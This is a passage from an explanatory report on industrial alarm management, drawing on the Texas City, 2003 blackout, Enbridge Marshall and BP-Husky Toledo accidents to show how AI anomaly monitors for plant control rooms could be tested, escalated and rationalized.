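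The outflow reading was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day with the valve shut. Subtracting that false flow still leaves a rise of about 30 feet an hour, so the check would still have worked. It would fail if the false outflow were close to the inflow. According to the CSB, the outflow, level and valve position readings at Milford Haven were all inaccurate, so a balance check would have been much less reliable there than at Texas City.

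A hazard this clear arguably should not be left to an operator at all. The tower had no automatic device to cut the feed when the liquid level got too high. CSB cites a ranking by the Center for Chemical Process Safety that rates automatic shutdowns as more reliable than procedures that people must carry out. The operator was on a 29th consecutive 12-hour shift and was also running two other units. The balance check could warn the operator early, and an independent shutdown could cut the feed if the warning had no effect.

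### A utility that lost its alarms without knowing

A much larger silent failure had occurred two years earlier, when the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working on the afternoon of the 14 August 2003 blackout. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

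The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the failure:

1. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing one alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the screens or the printed log.
2. At 14:41 the main server failed. The system moved its programs to a backup server, including the alarm program in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
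3. At 15:08 computer staff finished restarting the main server. The startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still stuck.

The server failures triggered automatic pages to the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:05 the first of three major lines had touched a tree and tripped. The operators did not know this, and when outside organisations and their own field staff phoned to report trouble, they discounted the calls because their own information looked fine. They took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, a habit experimenters call reliance. Most of the control system was still collecting valid data, so if the operators had known about the server failures, they could have checked the other screens by hand.

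There were clues that the alarm system had failed. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59. The absence of alarms was also a clue. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report of the North American body for grid reliability, says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system, and that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* says they discovered the failure at 15:41, when the control-room lights flickered.

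A simple program could have detected the silence much sooner. If "scores" of alarms in 90 minutes is read conservatively as 40, there was one every 2.25 minutes on average. If alarms arrived at random, the chance of a gap longer than *t* minutes would be e^(−*t*/2.25). For 20 minutes this is about one in 7,000, so with 640 gaps a day such a silence would occur by chance about once every 11 days. A warning after 20 minutes would have come at 14:34, half an hour before the first of the three lines tripped. Real alarms come in bursts with longer lulls between them, so the waiting time would need to be set using the control room's own records.

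NERC objects to naming a failed alarm program as a cause of the blackout, and holds decisions by people and organisations responsible. The three lines would probably have stayed in service if FirstEnergy had not let trees grow too close to them. But NERC also lists the lack of any system for detecting alarm failure as a separate cause, one that could have broken the chain of events if it had been fixed.

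### Testing the monitor and showing that it works

An AI monitor should raise no flags most of the time, so a failed monitor looks much like a working one. The operator needs a visible sign that it is working. At FirstEnergy's restart, the stalled alarm program passed a check that it was running, so that check is not enough. It would be better to test the monitor's output. A second computer could insert a test event every few minutes, confirm that the resulting flag reached the operator's display system, and show the time of the last success. The test flags would stay off the alarm list.

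If a test fails, both the operator and the computer staff should get an alarm. This meets the definition of an alarm because it has a defined response, which is to check the main screens manually and take outside reports more seriously until the monitor is working again.

An alarm test has to include the part that might fail. The drum that overflowed at Texas City had a high-level alarm, which technicians tested every six months. They commonly pushed its float up with a rod. This showed that the switch worked, but not that the float would rise with the liquid. After the accident, CSB found a hole in the float that had probably been there beforehand. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid in the float's chamber instead, which would have exposed the fault. Forcing an AI monitor's error score above its threshold is like using the rod. Engineers should instead alter a copy of the sensor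 data and run it through the whole system, from input to display.

The monitor's inputs need checking too. If a data link freezes and keeps repeating its last values, as FirstEnergy's charts did, some monitors may register only an unusually steady plant. Showing the age of the newest reading would reveal a stopped link, if the timestamp comes from the sensor and not from the computer repeating the value.

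A "working" light could also lead operators to trust a monitor too much, because the monitor can pass routine tests and still miss a danger that it learned to classify as normal. Some test cases should therefore be based on the plant's physics instead of its past records. For the Texas City tower, one case would combine a closed outlet, a steady feed, a slowly falling gauge and a calculated level of 60 feet. A monitor trained on the earlier startups might well raise no alarm in this test, and the engineers would find that out before the next startup.

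## Marshall, 2010: pipeline leak alarms explained away

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan. Leak-detection software raised an alarm within about five minutes, and many more the next morning. Each time, the staff decided the cause was harmless. They restarted the pipeline twice and learned of the break more than 17 hours after it happened, when a worker from another company phoned to report oil in a creek.

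*Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, puts the spill at 843,444 gallons. Enbridge pumped 81% of that into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by July 2012. A later settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency added a $61 million penalty.

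The alarms at Marshall sounded repeatedly, and the people who received them had to work out what they meant. This differs from Texas City and FirstEnergy, where the most important alarms never sounded.

### Comparing the oil going in with the oil coming out

Enbridge's detector, the Material Balance System, used a physical model of the pipeline instead of one learned from data. It applied the same bookkeeping as a mass balance on a tank:

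imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

Meters measure the first two volumes. The software has to calculate the third, because the amount of oil in a pipe varies with pressure and temperature. The imbalance stays near zero when all the oil is accounted for, so if it keeps growing, some may be escaping.

The broken pipeline, Line 6B, runs 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. The software treated it as two sections that met at the Marshall pump station and calculated the imbalance in each over three periods. NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Group Chairman Factual Report* (2012) gives the approximate thresholds used to calculate the leak rates below.

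| Period | Imbalance that triggers an alarm | Equivalent leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 m³ | 600 m³ an hour |
| 20 minutes | 100 m³ | 300 m³ an hour |
| 2 hours | 300 m³ | 150 m³ an hour |

A five-minute alarm therefore indicates the largest leak, and a two-hour alarm can reveal one a quarter of that size.

The model assumes that the pipe is full of liquid. Where the pressure drops too low, usually at high points along the route, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap, which pipeline staff call column separation. When the pumps start again, the incoming oil has to fill the gap before much reaches the far end. More oil goes in than comes out and the pressure beyond the gap stays low, just as in a large leak, so the software reports an imbalance although nothing has escaped.

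The difference shows up with time, because a gap has a limited volume:

time to fill = volume of the gap ÷ (inflow − outflow)

Once that time has passed, the pressure should rise and the imbalance should stop growing. With a large leak, neither happens. But evidence of a gap in the oil does not rule out a leak, because oil draining from a broken pipe also leaves a gap. The staff may well have been right that the oil column had separated but wrong about the cause.

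The software could detect an imbalance, but people had to diagnose the cause. Practitioners using newer AI monitors still find this division of work difficult.

### Three shifts, one explanation

One operator in Enbridge's control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, ran Line 6B and three other pipelines. A leak-detection analyst interpreted the software's alarms for the whole network. Two shift leads supervised the operators, and an on-call supervisor ranked above the shift leads.

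The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The pump station at Marshall shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost at once, including one for low pressure. A five-minute leak alarm followed at 6:03. The operator told a shift lead, who contacted the analyst. At 6:05 the analyst told the operator that column separation near Marshall had caused the alarm. The alarm cleared about a minute later, as these alarms do when oil stops flowing. The operator and a colleague acting as mentor later said this had ended their concern about the low pressure.

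A second shift took over at about 8 p.m. and restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The first leak alarm came at 4:12, and the new analyst also attributed it to column separation. Enbridge's procedures required the operator to shut the line down if the column had not rejoined within ten minutes, which meant by 4:14. At 4:24 the pressure just beyond Marshall was still below 1 psi, and two more leak alarms had arrived. A shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping.

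Another operator then produced a draft procedure that Enbridge had not approved. Under it, the ten-minute limit began only after the estimated time needed to fill the gap, which a shift lead put at about 20 minutes. Even the draft would have required stopping the pumps at 4:34, 30 minutes after the restart, but they ran for 59 minutes, until 5:03. By then the operator had told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

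At about 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, and the analyst joined the call. The figures they discussed should have ended the debate. Enbridge had pumped in about 1,600 m³ and received 270 m³ at the other end, and the staff estimated that 632 m³ had drained out during the shutdown. That leaves

1,600 − 270 − 632 = 698 m³

or about 184,000 gallons, with no explanation. The shift lead remarked that the oil was either packed into the line somewhere or on the ground. The analyst argued that the pumps had not pushed hard enough, because the Niles station upstream was out of use while an inspection device passed through the line. The supervisor saw two choices, to consider it a leak or to try again, and approved another try.

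The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52. More leak alarms went off, and the pressure beyond Marshall never exceeded 4 psi. The staff concluded that they needed still more pumping power.

An operator on the third shift found the missing oil hard to believe, looked back through the previous evening's data, and saw that the pressure at Marshall had collapsed during the shutdown. At 10:16 a shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought a computer or instrument fault was more likely, since nobody had phoned to report a leak, and agreed to a third restart. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the night before, but none of those calls had reached Enbridge. A call finally reached the company at 11:17, before anyone had restarted the pumps, and staff closed the valves on either side of the break within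 minutes.

### Why the explanation lasted so long

At 6:05 on the first evening, column separation was a reasonable guess. One analyst told investigators that it accounted for three in five calls in a typical shift, and few operators had ever experienced a rupture. But those calls came from Enbridge's whole network. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three leak alarms to column separation in the previous two years, all far downstream of Marshall, and the ground at Marshall is fairly flat. Nobody checked Line 6B's alarm history, which would have made the harmless explanation look much weaker.

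The control room's terminology also led staff to treat an inconclusive alarm as if there were no leak. When the model showed vapour in the pipe, the software could not tell whether there was a leak. The analyst's instructions in that case were to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable and leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. But the control room's procedures expected the analyst to call an alarm either "valid" or "false". During the 6:35 call, the supervisor asked which it was, and the analyst answered "just call it a false alarm". A false alarm allowed the line to restart without further approval.

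Nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. The operator had the authority to stop the line but relied on the analyst to interpret the alarm, and assumed that the analyst and shift leads had checked the pressure history. The analyst later said that examining the pressures was the operator's job. Enbridge had chosen its shift leads more for their ability to manage people than for technical skill, and the supervisor deferred to the analyst. Four people could each believe that someone else had ruled out a leak. The NTSB describes the analyst as the team's leader in practice, although the analyst was outside the chain of command.

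Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute limit after a similar rupture in Minnesota in 1991, when staff in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped into the broken line for more than an hour. That spill reached 1.7 million gallons. By 2010, according to one operator, staff had become used to exceeding the limit because they normally closed a gap by continuing to pump. Every gap that closed after 15 or 20 minutes would have made the rule look unnecessary, much as each uneventful startup at Texas City had made the level alarm look routine.

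Enbridge also had a rule requiring an immediate shutdown after three signs of a leak. A sudden pressure drop, an automatic station shutdown and a leak alarm all counted as signs, and all three had occurred by 6:03 p.m. But the rule applied only to unexplained events, and the staff had an explanation. A rule with this exception gives little protection when the explanation is wrong.

### Handing over an unresolved alarm

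When the second shift arrived, the leak alarm had been off the screen for two hours. The handover was verbal. Enbridge's procedure listed what staff had to pass on but did not require a written record, and the US rule on control-room management was not yet binding. The first operator said afterwards that the alarms had come up in the handover, but the second operator denied hearing about them. One of the incoming shift leads did not hear about the alarm, the shutdown or the planned restart.

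The clearest evidence of a rupture dated from the first shift, but when the second shift ran into trouble, its shift leads and analyst searched the data back only to the 4 a.m. restart. From that point on, the pressure at Marshall looked merely low. The record from 5:58 p.m. would have shown it falling to zero during a shutdown.

The third shift did learn of the problem, but it was described to them as a presumed column separation. Their operator made progress by going back to the readings instead of starting from that diagnosis. A new shift may be the best chance to correct a mistaken diagnosis, and handing over only the conclusion wastes that chance. The incoming operator should get the original readings, the time of the first alarm and the open questions, and should ideally look at the readings before hearing colleagues' interpretation.

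The software made this harder by clearing its alarm when the flow stopped. This kind of calculation has little to measure in a stopped pipeline, so the cleared alarm was not evidence that the pipe was sound. Engineers could latch such an alarm, which would keep it active until someone records what caused it and how they know. The alarm would then still have been active when the second shift started.

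National Energy Board (2013), the Canadian regulator's report on its control room inspections after the accident, describes a new handover form that both operators sign. Every form in a sample had both signatures, but some operators had not ticked off the documents they were supposed to review, and the supervisor did not seem to have noticed. A signature does not show that the incoming operator understood the problem.

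### What the operator needed with the alarm

At 4:12 a.m. the operator got an imbalance alarm, and then a single explanation for it by phone. An escalation that listed the competing explanations side by side would have been harder to dismiss. By the time the pumps stopped at 5:03, it could have included the following.

| Evidence | If the cause is only a vapour gap | If the pipe has ruptured |
|---|---|---|
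| More oil going in than coming out | Expected until the gap fills | Expected |
| No more than 3 psi beyond Marshall after 59 minutes | Unlikely, unless the gap is far larger than estimated | Expected |
| Pressure at Marshall fell to zero during the shutdown | Possible | Expected |
| Fairly flat ground, with no column-separation alarms there in two years | Counts against it | Little bearing |
| Niles station out of use | Helps explain the low pressure | Little bearing |

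The last row belongs in the table even though it favours the wrong answer, because an operator who finds that a monitor has left out an obvious innocent explanation will probably trust the rest of its evidence less. The table also shows that the alarm itself contributes little to the diagnosis, since more oil going in than coming out fits both causes. One pressure reading at the right time is much more informative than ten further alarms reporting the same imbalance, which add almost nothing. An AI monitor that repeats its flag with rising confidence could mislead people, because it would be counting the same evidence again.

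Most of the information was already on the screens, but scattered, as at Milford Haven. The National Energy Board noted that even after Enbridge's improvements, analysts viewed the plots of imbalance, flow and pressure one after another. The Board suggested putting them on one large screen.

An escalation also needs a deadline, which designers can set by deciding how much damage they will accept. During the first restart, the operator reported pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, or 6,600 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute limit would cap the oil pumped into a broken pipe at 66,000 gallons, while the draft procedure's 30 minutes would have allowed 198,000. If the staff had stopped after ten minutes and not restarted, they would have kept more than 600,000 gallons out of the wetland and river.

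The draft procedure contained a sensible idea, because filling a large gap can take longer than ten minutes and people are tempted to break a limit that ignores this. But the estimate of the filling time has to come before the pumps start, and someone who isn't trying to get the line running should check it. At Marshall, the shift lead made the estimate while oil was already flowing, and assumed that a gap was the only problem.

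When the deadline passes, the line should default to a safe state, with the pumps stopped and the valves closed, until someone has inspected the pipe. Enbridge's approved procedure for column separation was similar and included a search for leaks in the field before any restart, but it had no means of enforcement when four people agreed to carry on. The control system could run the countdown and then stop the pumps in a controlled sequence unless a named person enters a reason and new evidence for continuing. Entering "column separation" without a rise in pressure would not be enough.

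The inspection must cover the place where the leak might be. Shortly before 8 a.m., an electrician correctly told the control room that there was no oil on the ground at the Marshall station, but the break was 0.6 miles downstream.

Choosing the named person is hard. The operator has the authority to stop the line, but the operator on the second shift described an overwhelming workload from running four pipelines. It may be better to make the operator responsible for the shutdown, which would then require no analysis, and make someone with more time responsible for showing that a restart is safe. Enbridge later created a senior technical advisor role to assess abnormal conditions, separate from the supervisor who manages the staff.

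### The cost of stopping the line

Stopping a pipeline at every doubtful alarm would be expensive. Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift in 2010, so stopping each time would have meant roughly three to eight shutdowns a day across the network. Line 6B alone carried about 11.9 million gallons a day, so each hour of delay would hold up about half a million gallons. Shutdowns and startups also set off leak alarms, so some shutdowns would lead to others. Repeated pressure changes from stopping and restarting can also make fatigue cracks in the pipe grow.

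A stop is worth its cost when

chance of a rupture > cost of the stop ÷ damage the stop would prevent

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unnecessary stop costs $100,000 and that continuing to pump into a rupture adds $500 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a rupture is above one in 5,000. If one call in ten years concerns a rupture, the chance for any single call is between one in 12,000 and one in 31,000, too low to justify stopping at once. But if half an hour of pumping without any rise in pressure is 100 times as likely with a rupture as with a gap, the chance rises to between one in 120 and one in 310. Stopping is then clearly right, even though the harmless explanation is still more than 99% likely. The staff at Marshall argued about which explanation was more probable, but the decision depended on whether a rupture was still possible.

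This favours a short period for diagnosis followed by a compulsory stop, rather than an immediate shutdown or an open-ended investigation. It also favours a stricter standard for restarting than for stopping. At 5:03 a.m. the line was shut down, so the expense and disruption of stopping it had already been incurred. Waiting for someone to walk the first mile or so on either side of the Marshall station would have delayed deliveries by perhaps an hour or two, and the line had just stood idle for ten hours to suit the delivery schedule.

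Enbridge's later changes moved in this direction. According to the National Energy Board, any confirmed column separation now counted as a sign of a leak, three such signs required a shutdown, and the analyst had to finish assessing an alarm within ten minutes. Staff detected two later large leaks on other lines within an acceptable time and shut those lines down immediately. Two leaks are few to judge the stricter rules by, and their drawbacks are hard to assess without a count of unnecessary shutdowns.

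Better detection makes strict rules less burdensome. One Enbridge line had far more false alarms than a similar one, apparently because the model handled a friction-reducing additive poorly, and the company reported fewer after correcting the calculation. Enbridge was also introducing alarm thresholds that change with operating conditions, to reduce false alarms while flows and pressures are unsettled and to catch smaller leaks when they are steady. Catching smaller leaks is welcome, but loosening thresholds in unsettled conditions could suppress the alarms that were right at Marshall, where Line 6B broke during a shutdown and most of the oil escaped during startups.

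## Toledo, 2022: how an alarm flood is measured

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there and caused about $597 million in damage and lost use. A single control-room console received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, an average of one every 12 seconds, whereas the staff at Marshall had hours to argue about a few leak alarms.

The CSB investigated the accident and published alarm counts for that day and for most of the year. Readers can use these counts to compare the industry's usual measures of an alarm flood with what the operators faced. The accident would barely have shown up in the most widely used measure.

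### How liquid got into the fuel gas

The trouble started the evening before, in a drum that separates water from naphtha, a light, highly flammable liquid. The refinery had fitted the drum with a new water gauge that summer. Water spilled into the naphtha outlet when the new gauge read 69%, but the old gauge would have read 100% at the same level, and nobody had told the operators about the difference. The spilled water upset equipment downstream, and at 8:12 the next morning a drain line broke off a vibrating pipe and naphtha leaked out. Staff shut down the unit that normally treated the naphtha and bypassed the gas plant ahead of it, but kept the crude distillation unit running.

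The final sequence began that afternoon:

1. At 1:30 p.m., an outside operator closed the bottom outlet of a tower in the bypassed gas plant.
2. Shortly before 5 p.m., the new shift cut off the light crude oil feeding the distillation unit, which upset it. By 5:41 the naphtha drum was 89% full, and an operator opened a valve to send the excess to the tower. The operators meant to store it in a vessel beyond the tower, but the tower's outlet was still closed.
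3. The tower filled. Its two high-level alarms sounded at 5:53, and an operator shelved both at 6:06.
4. At 6:09 naphtha began to spill through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum, which normally holds only gas on its way to furnaces and boilers.
5. That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, at a reading of 10%. A more urgent alarm followed at 6:15, at 85%. A minute later an operator radioed the outside crew to check the drum.
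6. The crew opened its drains, but naphtha kept arriving. The brothers then removed a flange and let the liquid run onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46.

An operator finally closed the valve feeding the tower at 7:04.

Between 6:10 and 6:17 the console received 55 alarms, which CSB thinks probably delayed the response to the fuel gas drum. The delay mattered, but even with a perfect response, operators would have had little time, because the drum's reading rose 75 percentage points in five minutes. They had more time to respond to the tower's alarms, which sounded 16 minutes before any liquid reached the fuel gas drum, and closing one valve would have been enough.

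The refinery could also have avoided relying on alarms here. In 2016, while planning the gas plant, BP dropped a safeguard that would have closed this valve automatically when the tower's level got too high. In 2019, naphtha overflowed through the same bypass into the same drum, but none was released to the ground. The investigation of that incident made recommendations only about a plugged line elsewhere in the plant.

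### Three published limits

ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. It also tells plants to analyse the number of floods and each one's duration, alarm count and peak rate, but sets no targets for these.

Two other bodies set limits for shorter periods. In its guide EEMUA 191, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose members own and operate industrial plants, rates the alarm load after an upset. The ASM Consortium, an industry group concerned with abnormal situations, gives a peak rate above which a plant should assess the effect on its operators.

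| Guidance | Measure | Limit | Toledo, 20 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA-18.2 | Share of time in flood, over at least 30 days | Less than about 1% | 68.75% for the day, but no limit applies to a single day |
| ASM Consortium | Peak number of alarms in 10 minutes | Above 50 calls for an assessment | Above 50 for four hours |
| EEMUA 191 | Alarms in 10 minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, over 100 is excessive | Peak of 281 on the night shift |

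EEMUA warns that at more than 100 alarms in 10 minutes, operators will very likely stop using the alarm system. The night shift's peak was nearly three times that, and slightly above the rate at Milford Haven. In the 75 minutes from 5:30 p.m., the console received 765 alarms, an average of 102 every 10 minutes. Two operators seem to have shared a console that normally had one, but splitting the peak equally would still have left each with 140 alarms in 10 minutes. In practice the load does not divide evenly, since both operators need to know when a tower is filling.

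ISA's measure counts a flooded period with 11 alarms the same as one with 281, although an operator might get through 11 by working quickly. The short-term limits capture this difference, so they describe the operator's situation much better.

Any limit on the length of a flood also needs a rule for when the flood ends. From 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m., all but four of the 72 ten-minute periods had more than 10 alarms. If a single period with 10 or fewer alarms ends a flood, there were four floods before and during the fire, and the longest lasted six and a half hours. CSB treats the whole period as one flood of nearly 12 hours, which seems closer to the operators' experience because ten quieter minutes are not enough to work through the backlog and find out what is wrong with the plant.

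Fixed periods miss some bursts too. If 20 alarms arrive between 3:05 and 3:15, 10 could fall in each of two periods, and neither period would count as a flood. A window that moves forward a minute at a time would catch the burst.

None of the measures in the table counts an alarm that should have sounded but did not, so a missing alarm makes the results look very slightly better. At 6:30 p.m. the reading from a gas detector near the fuel gas drum passed its alarm limit, and at 6:39 it showed enough vapour to burn. The detector's horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, which showed only the numerical reading. There is no evidence that anyone in the control room knew the brothers were releasing naphtha onto the ground.

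### How a month hides a seven-hour flood

The weakness of a monthly limit is easiest to see in hours:

1% × 30 days × 24 hours = 7.2 hours

A console can therefore meet the target even if it is in flood for seven hours in a row on one person's shift, as long as the rest of the month is quiet. It can also meet the target with 43 separate ten-minute floods spread over the month. The percentages are almost the same, but only the long flood keeps one operator overloaded for most of a shift.

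The Toledo console's record shows how this works out. The hours in flood below follow from CSB's percentages.

| Period in 2022 | State of the refinery | Alarms an hour | Time in flood | Hours in flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Running | 4.85 | 0.18% | 1.3 |
| February | Running | 5.65 | 0.30% | 2.0 |
| March | Running | 8.13 | 1.32% | 9.8 |
| April | Shutdown for maintenance | 7.20 | 1.10% | 7.9 |
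| May | Down | 2.72 | 0.60% | 4.5 |
| June | Down | 2.44 | 0.53% | 3.8 |
| July | Startup | 31.17 | 13.13% | 98 |
| August | Partial shutdown and restart | 15.39 | 3.94% | 29 |
| 20 September | Day of the accident | 254.50 | 68.75% | 16.5 |

The CSB says most months of 2022 were within ISA's targets, which is true if March and April count as "about 1%". Only four of the eight months were strictly below 1%, and the refinery was down during two of those.

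September's monthly figures would not have looked bad, even with the fatal flood. If the other 29 days had been as quiet as January and February, the month would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour and spent about 2.5% of the time in flood. Both figures are better than August's, which fell under "improving", the middle of three grades on BP's own scale. September would probably have received the same grade, and its figures would have come out after the deaths.

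The monthly figures did include one strong warning. July's 98 hours of flood put the console in BP's worst grade, "challenging", two months before the accident. For that grade, BP's guidance required weekly reviews, a report to the site's leadership and an action plan with resources assigned to it. CSB did not determine whether the refinery complied over the long term. The lack of a limit for single floods is therefore only part of the explanation, because a plant can also ignore a good measure. Even if a startup caused July's floods, they were still a reason for concern, because the tower at Texas City overflowed during a startup.

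A monthly average can also hide a burst of flags from an AI monitor. Suppose a monitor raises no flags for 29 days, then sends 400 during one seven-hour upset. Over the month, it averages only 0.6 flags an hour. During the upset, it sends about 9.5 every 10 minutes. That rate is just below the flood marker, but it is almost all an operator can handle, and the operator also has to deal with the ordinary alarms. A plant considering a monitor should add the monitor's flags to the existing alarms and measure the total during past upsets.

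### Targets for a single flood

In June 2024 the CSB recommended that ISA revise ISA-18.2 to include targets for the number of floods and for the duration, alarm count and peak rate of each. At a minimum, it wanted a peak-rate limit, such as EEMUA's or the ASM Consortium's, above which a plant would have to improve its alarms.

ISA replied that it intended to do this and supplied a plan and timetable, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). On 13 May 2025 the board classed the recommendation as open with an acceptable response, meaning the planned action would satisfy it once carried out. In autumn 2026, the newest decisions in CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* included no further change.

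In late 2022, ISA reported that its alarm committee was starting on a third revision of the standard, but the revision had not appeared among ISA's announcements of new publications by June 2026. The American National Standards Institute's web store labels the 2016 edition "historical", which could mean that a replacement has come out since, or only that the edition is ten years old.

The refinery's new owner moved faster, though its first alarm policy kept the monthly measure. After CSB objected, the company adopted EEMUA's limits and began measuring floods daily as well as monthly, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for the site. It now records every ten-minute period in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms, and its process control team reviews each of these periods and decides what to fix. CSB accepted this in December 2024 and reported significantly better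 alarm performance on the crude unit's console, but gave no figures.

The number of different alarm points in each flood would be a useful fifth target alongside the four CSB proposed. The 765 alarms in those 75 minutes came from 203 points, and six of those points produced 47.2% of the alarms. A flood of 765 alarms from six faulty points would need very different repairs from one in which 765 points each sounded once, even though the total is the same.

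Engineers see measures like these days or weeks later, but the same count could also be useful during a flood. By noon on the day of the accident, the flood had lasted about five hours. CSB believes that shutting the unit down, or circulating its contents without new feed, would probably have let the staff cope with the alarms and find the open valve. A live counter could notify the shift supervisor after, say, 30 minutes above 50 alarms per 10 minutes. The supervisor, who is not trying to read the alarms, would then decide whether to keep the unit running. A shutdown sets off alarms of its own, so the supervisor would need a procedure written in advance. Toledo had no guidance on which abnormal conditions required a shutdown.

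### The alarms an operator shelved

Shelving is meant for alarms that the operator already knows about and does not need to hear again. The tower's high-level alarms probably seemed to qualify, because the operators had opened the valve to the tower 12 minutes before the alarms sounded and had reason to expect liquid there. But they expected the liquid to flow through, and the high level was an early sign that it was not getting out.

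The alarms had been on the list for 13 minutes before they were shelved, so shelving them did not remove the first warning. Three minutes after the shelving, naphtha reached the fuel gas drum, and the staff struggled to empty it for the next 37 minutes. During that time, the list of active alarms included the drum but not the overfull tower that was feeding it.

The refinery let operators shelve some alarms for as long as 12 hours. A shorter limit would have helped only if it had run out within minutes. It would be better to end shelving in response to events in the plant. When the fuel gas drum's alarm sounded at 6:10, the system could have restored the shelved alarms of any vessel that could overflow into the drum and displayed them beside the drum's alarm. Engineers would have to list these connections, and the 2019 overflow had already revealed this one.

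An automatic filter could repeat the operator's mistake on a larger scale. A program trained on past shelving decisions would learn from that evening that a high tower level alarm is safe to hide during an upset. Either that program or a simpler rule that hides any acknowledged alarm after ten minutes could hide the alarm while the level was still rising.

### The most frequent alarm was a clue

In those last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. The meter normally measured only gas, but liquid was now passing through it. The alarm's description therefore named the liquid's source and destination, which the operators did not know.

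CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the alarm, and suggests that the flood may have left the operators unable to work out why it kept sounding. BP had also not communicated effectively with them about the 2019 overflow, which had followed the same route. At 6:32 the brothers' draining made one of the drum's two level gauges drop to zero, so an operator briefly thought the level was falling.

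An engineer who saw only the counts would probably remove this alarm first. It looks like a typical nuisance alarm, and many automatic filters would start with it too. A filter can either merge the repeats into one line or suppress the alarm because it is frequent, and the two methods have almost the same effect on the operator's workload. The estimates below use CSB's totals for the 75 minutes.

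| Treatment | Alarms in 75 minutes | Average per 10 minutes | Flow alarm still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 765 | 102 | Yes, among many others |
| Suppress the six most frequent points | 404 | 54 | No |
| Show each of those six once | 410 | 55 | Yes |
| Show all 203 points once each | 203 | 27 | Yes |

There seems to be no good reason to suppress the six points rather than merge their repeats. Suppression would have spared the operators only six more alarms, and one of those was the best clue on the list. A frequent alarm may only have a badly set limit, but it may also signal a serious fault in the plant.

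The usual remedies for repeating alarms differ in the same way. CSB suggests that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. At 22 alarms a minute, the flow was crossing its limit every 2.7 seconds on average, so it cannot have stayed above the limit for long each time. If the alarm had sounded only after ten seconds of continuous high flow, it might have stayed silent throughout that minute. Requiring ten seconds of normal flow before the alarm cleared would instead have turned the 22 alarms into one long one. Engineers who test a delay only by how many alarms it removes would prefer the first option, even though it could leave operators unaware of the high flow.

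To replace the repeated alarms, a merged line should give the times of the first and latest alarms and the count, so that an operator can see whether a condition is still going on and getting more active. If the line stays where the first alarm appeared, it can scroll out of sight, as the flare drum's alarm may have done at Milford Haven. If it jumps to the top with each repeat, it pushes everything else down.

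Frequency can still be useful to a filter that compares it with the same alarm's history. An alarm that sounds 20 times an hour every week is probably a nuisance, but one that normally sounds once a month and has just sounded 20 times should rank higher. The history has to come from before the upset. If a program updated its baseline every few minutes, that baseline could have included more than 11 hours of the flood by 6:30 p.m., and the program might have treated liquid in the fuel gas line as normal.

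Even perfect merging would not have ended the flood. If each point had been shown only once, the operators would still have received about 27 alarms every 10 minutes, which EEMUA rates as hard to cope with. CSB concludes that with fuller use of deadbands and delays, the operators could have prevented or stopped the flow into the drum. They would certainly have had a better chance, but at that alarm rate the conclusion seems somewhat optimistic. Reducing the rate from 27 to 10 would have required someone to decide, before the upset, which of the 203 points needed an operator's attention.

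## Alarm rationalization applied to the output of an AI detector

In alarm rationalization, a team of people who know the plant decides in advance which conditions should trigger an alarm. They take the candidate alarms one at a time and ask what the operator would do about each. Engineers developed the procedure for fixed limits on single readings, but a team can apply it in the same way to an AI monitor's flags. Some flags pass, some should go to maintenance staff, and an anomaly score alone fails.

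Besides ISA-18.2, two documents set out the procedure. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), also known as IEC 62682, from the ISA standard. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the guide EEMUA 191, now uses the same terms as the standards, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The three are close enough to treat as one procedure.

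### The procedure step by step

1. Write an alarm philosophy. This document defines an alarm, explains how to assign priorities, names the people responsible and lists the permitted ways of holding alarms back.
2. Collect candidates, for example from hazard reviews, operating procedures and past incidents. The IEC standard does not require a particular method, so an AI monitor's flags can go in with the rest.
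3. Justify each candidate. The team records the likely cause, the consequence if nobody acts, the operator's action and the time available, and removes any candidate that fails.
4. Choose the alarm's priority and its setting.
5. Design how the alarm behaves and how it appears on the screen.
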